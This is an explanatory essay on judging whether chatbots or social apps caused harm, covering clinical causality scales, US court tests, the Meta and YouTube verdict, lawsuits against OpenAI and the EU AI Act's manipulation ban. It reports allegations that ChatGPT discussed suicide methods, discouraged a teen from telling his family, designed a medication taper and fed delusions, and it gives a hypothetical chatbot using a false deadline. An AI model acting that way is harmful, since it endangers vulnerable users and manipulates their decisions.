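Doctors who suspect a side effect often use a checklist and seldom calculate a probability of necessity. The best-known checklist is the Naranjo scale, published in 1981. LiverTox, an American government database on drugs and the liver, gives the scale's ten questions and their points. A total of 9 or more means the drug "definitely" caused the reaction, 5 to 8 "probably", and 1 to 4 "possibly", while 0 or less means the link is "doubtful".

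The case of the woman who believed her dead brother had left a digital version of himself shows how the scale would work for a chatbot. As Pierre and colleagues report, she was 26 and began using GPT-4o after about 36 hours without enough sleep. She entered hospital hours after a second night of conversation, and recovered on an antipsychotic while her doctors withheld her stimulant. After she left, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a journey, she became delusional again. The scores below are one way of applying the scale to her first episode:

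| Question | Points for yes / no | Cautious score | Generous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 / 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the reaction follow the exposure? | +2 / −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve after stopping? | +1 / 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return after restarting? | +2 / −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 / +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 | 0 |
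| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly before? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm it? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 2 (possible) | 6 (probable) |

The timing question applies well to conversations, since chat logs have dates. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages before he began to spend most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot can't have started his psychosis, though it may have affected his recovery. But timing is weak evidence when exposure is constant. The 13-year-old girl in Aquilina's account had been messaging a chatbot for three months, so any event in her life during that time would have received the two points. The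 timing in the woman's case is also debatable. If her first questions about her brother already expressed the delusion, the cautious total falls to −1, or "doubtful".

Stopping is harder to interpret. A drug leaves the body after a patient stops taking it, but a person who stops using a chatbot keeps the belief or decision it encouraged. Ruth's pneumonia, for example, would not improve if she deleted the app. In psychosis, stopping usually coincides with treatment. Under the scale's instructions, an improvement that follows treatment of the underlying disease earns no point, so the cautious score is better here.

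Restarting an exposure comes closest to observing the same person with and without it. Patients sometimes return to a chatbot, but the exposure is rarely the same. By the time of her relapse, the woman was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues think this supports the possibility that the chatbot's role was coincidental. Restarting is impossible when the outcome is a suicide or a lost fortune.

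The search for other causes applies fully to chatbots and matters most to the assessment. Users of the scale are meant to score each possible cause separately and attribute the outcome to the one with the highest total. Psychosis is a known side effect of stimulants, so her stimulant would score 3 on the cautious reading and 6 on the generous one, at least as high as the chatbot. Her doctors changed her medication at about the same times as her chatbot use changed, so the scale can't separate their effects.

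Hours of use could stand in for dose, but distress also increases use. Earlier reactions to chatbots are worth recording, although they may show only that the person is vulnerable. An ordinary case has no blood test or placebo, so a chatbot can score at most 11 of the scale's 13 points. Chat logs are most informative about content, but the scale has no question about it. When Shah and Morrin's patient refused an antipsychotic, the log contained advice that matched his refusal, which is a kind of evidence no drug leaves.

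The other common system comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. Experts consider timing, plausibility, other explanations, and what happened when the patient stopped and restarted the drug. Instead of adding up points, they then choose a category: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional or unassessable. "Certain" requires that the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026) found evidence of this in only 0.4% of 1.48 million American reports from 2024. Its first sample of 325 assessments contained no "certain" cases, so very few chatbot cases would probably be rated "certain".

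Experts can apply either system inconsistently. LiverTox cites a study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers using the Naranjo scale agreed on only 45% of cases. In the study of American reports, three experts agreed well (0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but only after they had discussed their differences on practice cases. The study's best language model did well on "unlikely" and "probable" cases but poorly on "possible" ones, where many chatbot cases would fall.

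The categories are not probabilities either. Ruth would get two points for timing and one for her hospital record, and lose one because pneumonia can put someone in hospital whatever advice they get. The criteria about stopping and restarting don't apply. Her total of 2 means "possible", and she would get the same total in population A, where the probability of necessity is one in six, as in population B, where it is two in three.

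## How courts decide whether a platform or chatbot caused harm

If Ruth sued the company behind her chatbot in an American civil court, she would have to persuade a jury that the company did something wrong and that this more likely than not put her in hospital. Jurors should find for her on causation if they put the probability above 50%, but a rating of "possible" would not be enough.

### The legal tests

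Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which Ruth would have to show that she would have stayed out of hospital if the company had acted properly. This largely settles the comparison condition, which is whatever a careful company would have done. If the company's mistake was to release a model that didn't ask about pain when breathing, the court would compare what happened with an evening in which the chatbot did ask, rather than one in which Ruth didn't use a chatbot.

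The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, as when either of Ruth's two reassuring replies would have kept her at home. California's courts therefore ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor", which the state's standard instruction defines as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. An optional sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the but-for test often still applies as part of the broader one. The Judicial Council of California's model verdict form, *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2025), has separate questions on negligence and causation, so a jury can find a company careless but not liable.

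Plaintiffs who blame a drug, a chemical or an app usually have to prove two kinds of causation. General causation means the exposure can cause this type of harm in people, and specific causation means it did so in the plaintiff. Studies of groups mainly help with the first, while medical records, testimony and chat logs help with the second.

Suicide raises a further difficulty because courts have traditionally treated it as an intervening act, a deliberate choice that breaks the legal link between someone else's carelessness and the death. A company could therefore win even if a jury believed that the person would still be alive without its chatbot's replies. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is not liable if the person who died understood the act and could have refrained from it, but may be liable if the carelessness caused an uncontrollable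 impulse. Courts also make exceptions for hospitals and jails, which have a duty to protect people in their custody.

### Doubling the risk

"More likely than not" corresponds to a probability of necessity above 50%. If that probability equals the excess fraction, 1 − 1 / relative risk, the relative risk must be above 2 to meet the standard.

Some courts have required statistical evidence to show that a product more than doubled the risk of harm. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law set this requirement for families who claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach in another Bendectin case, *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997). But in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer, the New Jersey Supreme Court treated a relative risk of 2, meaning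 a doubled risk, as only one piece of evidence. An expert could also consider how heavily the patient had been exposed and whether he had other risk factors. Even the *Daubert* court accepted that evidence about the individual could make up for a lower relative risk.

New Jersey's approach fits the mathematics better. The relative risk of hospitalization was 1.2 in both populations A and B, so a strict threshold would defeat Ruth's claim in both, even though the chatbot more likely than not caused her hospitalization in population B. The threshold can also wrongly favour plaintiffs. If distressed people are more likely to use chatbots, users could have three times the suicide risk of non-users without chatbots causing any of the deaths.

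Trials are far too small to detect even a doubling of suicide risk, so plaintiffs could seldom use them to meet a strict threshold for causation. If courts required such evidence, nearly every suicide claim would fail, whether or not a chatbot was responsible.

### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old whom the court called K.G.M., said the apps had addicted her as a child. She started using YouTube at six. Accounts differ on whether she joined Instagram at nine or eleven.

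In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), the jurors answered seven questions about Meta, two of them about causation. They found that Meta's negligence in designing or operating Instagram was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and that its failure to warn users adequately was also a substantial factor.

Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jurors also had to disregard the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff saw. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The exposure was therefore the apps' design, including endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and similar features. Strictly, the counterfactual was a childhood with the same apps but without those features.

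K.G.M.'s lawyers relied on experts for general causation. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl noted that one expert, Bagot, had concluded that some of YouTube's features could cause the kinds of harm K.G.M. described. Kuhl left it to the jury to decide whether those features had caused harm in her case.

The evidence on specific causation came largely from K.G.M. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports her testimony that she withdrew from friends and family, ran to the school bathroom to check her "likes", and developed depression and a distorted view of her body. Before the trial, her mother said she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known the dangers. That supports the claim about warnings, but it is easy to be sure of this in hindsight.

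Meta pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home as another explanation. Both Meta and YouTube stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. YouTube's data showed that she watched Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for an average of about one minute a day.

The apps could still have contributed. Abuse may have made K.G.M. more vulnerable to them, in which case the harm could have required both. A therapist who doesn't ask about social media may not record it, just as Danish psychiatric staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The figure for Shorts is better evidence because it is a measurement, but it doesn't cover YouTube's other features or her early childhood, since Shorts launched in 2020, when she was about 14.

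The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%. The *Verdict Form* for damages had no line for the plaintiff's family or for TikTok and Snapchat, which had settled before the trial, and the two remaining companies' shares had to total 100%. The percentages therefore don't mean that Instagram caused 70% of her depression.

On 9 June 2026 Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta appealed in July. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quotes Meta's position that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". K.G.M.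 did not have to prove that Instagram was the only cause, though Meta's argument would be strong if that were required. YouTube appealed the week after Meta, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

### The suits against OpenAI

The suits against OpenAI are at a much earlier stage. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families who were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a California court is handling many of the private suits together and that lawyers filed four more in San Francisco on 14 October. The accounts that follow are allegations and replies, not findings.

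The best-known suit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a suicide note. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause his death. It argued that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke OpenAI's rules by getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

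His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. They don't settle whether ChatGPT caused his death, because a reply may make a difference to someone who is already vulnerable. The number of good replies also doesn't show that the bad ones had no effect.

In another of the San Francisco cases, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, blames ChatGPT for his son's death. He says that "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and that ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Mathias had written on the back of a painting that the "flourishing mind" suffers among people. If the log shows that ChatGPT introduced the idea, the painting would be good evidence that it influenced his thinking, but weaker evidence that he would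 have lived without that influence.

A Florida pastor's suit resembles Ruth's case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his allegation that bad advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. Under the but-for test, he would have to show both that better advice would have sent him to a doctor sooner and that earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism. If the probability of the first were 70% and that of the second, given the first, were 60%, the chance that better advice would have prevented the embolism would be 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. He should then lose even though each step is more likely than not, because the combined probability is below 50%.

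The causal chain is shorter in the case of a woman with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Doctors know that stopping such medication can bring seizures back. If the log contains the schedule and she followed it, the main remaining question is whether she would have stopped the medication anyway.

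OpenAI's defence is different when a user harms other people. One woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This argument could succeed even if the conversations influenced him.

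State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix write that the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite suicides, delusions and dangerous medical advice as examples, but a state can often win a deception claim by proving that a company misled consumers, without proving that a particular conversation caused a particular death. These suits could therefore succeed without resolving causation in any of the families' cases.

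### How lay people judge causation and fault

If these cases reach juries, ordinary people will decide most of them. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that people's judgements of causation depend on more than whether the outcome would have happened anyway.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had British and American participants read stories in which a person and an AI system were both involved in hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the losses. The approximate averages were:

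| Story | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The person orders the hacking and the AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| The AI asks for money and the person chooses to hack | 92 | 26 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the person carries it out | 84 | 56 |

Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without the person and without the AI. When the person ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses about equally unlikely in either case, yet they rated the person as more of a cause. Their causal ratings evidently also reflected who had intended the crime and who could have refused.

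In another version, the AI's developer had released it without safety tests or had ignored the results. Participants then rated the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, but their ratings of the AI barely changed. That is encouraging for plaintiffs, who will try to focus the jury on what OpenAI did before release. However, chatbot advice most resembles the cases in the last two rows of the table, where the AI gives an instruction and a person acts on it. Jurors who reason like the participants might hold the user mostly responsible, though perhaps less so for a suicidal teenager than for a bank robber.

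Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to the blame people place on an AI, which cannot be sued. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases and divide fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked for a new division.

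About 36% of participants had blamed the AI in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 divisions of blame that included the AI, the victim or the user took on part of the AI's share when it was removed. Some of this shift is arithmetic, because the remaining shares have to grow to total 100%. After allowing for this, blame still moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 divisions. For example, one participant first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. In the second division, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%.

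In one case, a user got a weight-loss plan from an AI and passed it to a friend with kidney problems, who ignored a warning to see a doctor. In the second division of fault, participants assigned the friend an average of 64%. In states that deny compensation to anyone at least half at fault, the friend would get nothing. But Nguyen and colleagues wrote the case so that the company played no part in the harm, so the result can't be used to predict how jurors would treat a company that had released a dangerous model. Real jurors also hear weeks of evidence and have to agree with one another.

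### The counterfactual test in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if three conditions hold:

- The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

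The second condition is a but-for test, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Tappin points out that the alternative could be no AI, a different version of the same AI, or information from another source. The ban applies even if the company did not intend to manipulate anyone, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover.

Suppose a chatbot sells a risky investment by falsely claiming that the offer ends tonight, and 8% of its users buy:

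| What users would otherwise have done | Share who would have bought | Chatbot's effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the same chatbot without the false deadline | 5% | +3 |
| Read advertisements | 8% | 0 |
| Talked to a salesperson on commission | 12% | −4 |
| Heard nothing about the investment | 2% | +6 |

The first row is the best reading of the Act, which bans techniques rather than chatbots, so the natural comparison is with the same system without the technique. The company's best defence would be the third row, but the false deadline isn't harmless just because a salesperson would do more damage. Tappin expects the first enforcement cases to shape the answer and knew of no major ones by mid-2026.

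This reading would also make the condition easier to test. A regulator could have the company randomly assign users to the two versions. If 8% bought with the deadline and 5% without it, and the difference was not due to chance, then at least 3% of users made a decision they would not otherwise have made. The regulator would not need to identify those users, because the Act covers effects on groups as well as individuals.

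### A verdict as evidence

A verdict for the plaintiff indicates that jurors who heard both sides found causation more likely than not. The Los Angeles jury deliberated for more than 40 hours, but Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* reports that it split 10–2 on questions about the companies' negligence. According to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), Judge Kuhl later found the evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that Instagram's design was a substantial factor. This means only that a reasonable jury could reach that conclusion, so her ruling adds less support for causation than a second opinion would.

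Researchers can't estimate how many people a product harmed by counting verdicts. Suppose 1,000 people sue, and for each there is a 60% chance that the product was necessary for the harm. If every jury estimates that chance correctly, all 1,000 win, although 400 of them would have suffered the same harm anyway. If the chance is 40%, all 1,000 lose, although the product harmed 400 of them.

A company can also win for reasons unrelated to causation, such as having no duty to the victim, so a defence verdict doesn't show that its product is safe. Courts don't hear from people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, because those people have no injury to sue over.

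Even if the Los Angeles verdict survives the appeals, it provides little evidence that any chatbot's advice caused harm. The jurors had to ignore what K.G.M. read and watched, whereas the families suing OpenAI mostly blame what ChatGPT wrote.

Trials can still produce evidence that researchers would struggle to get. Lawyers can demand internal documents, complete chat logs and medical records, and can question witnesses under oath. If OpenAI had to hand over the results of its comparisons between model versions, those results could be better evidence about causation than the verdict.
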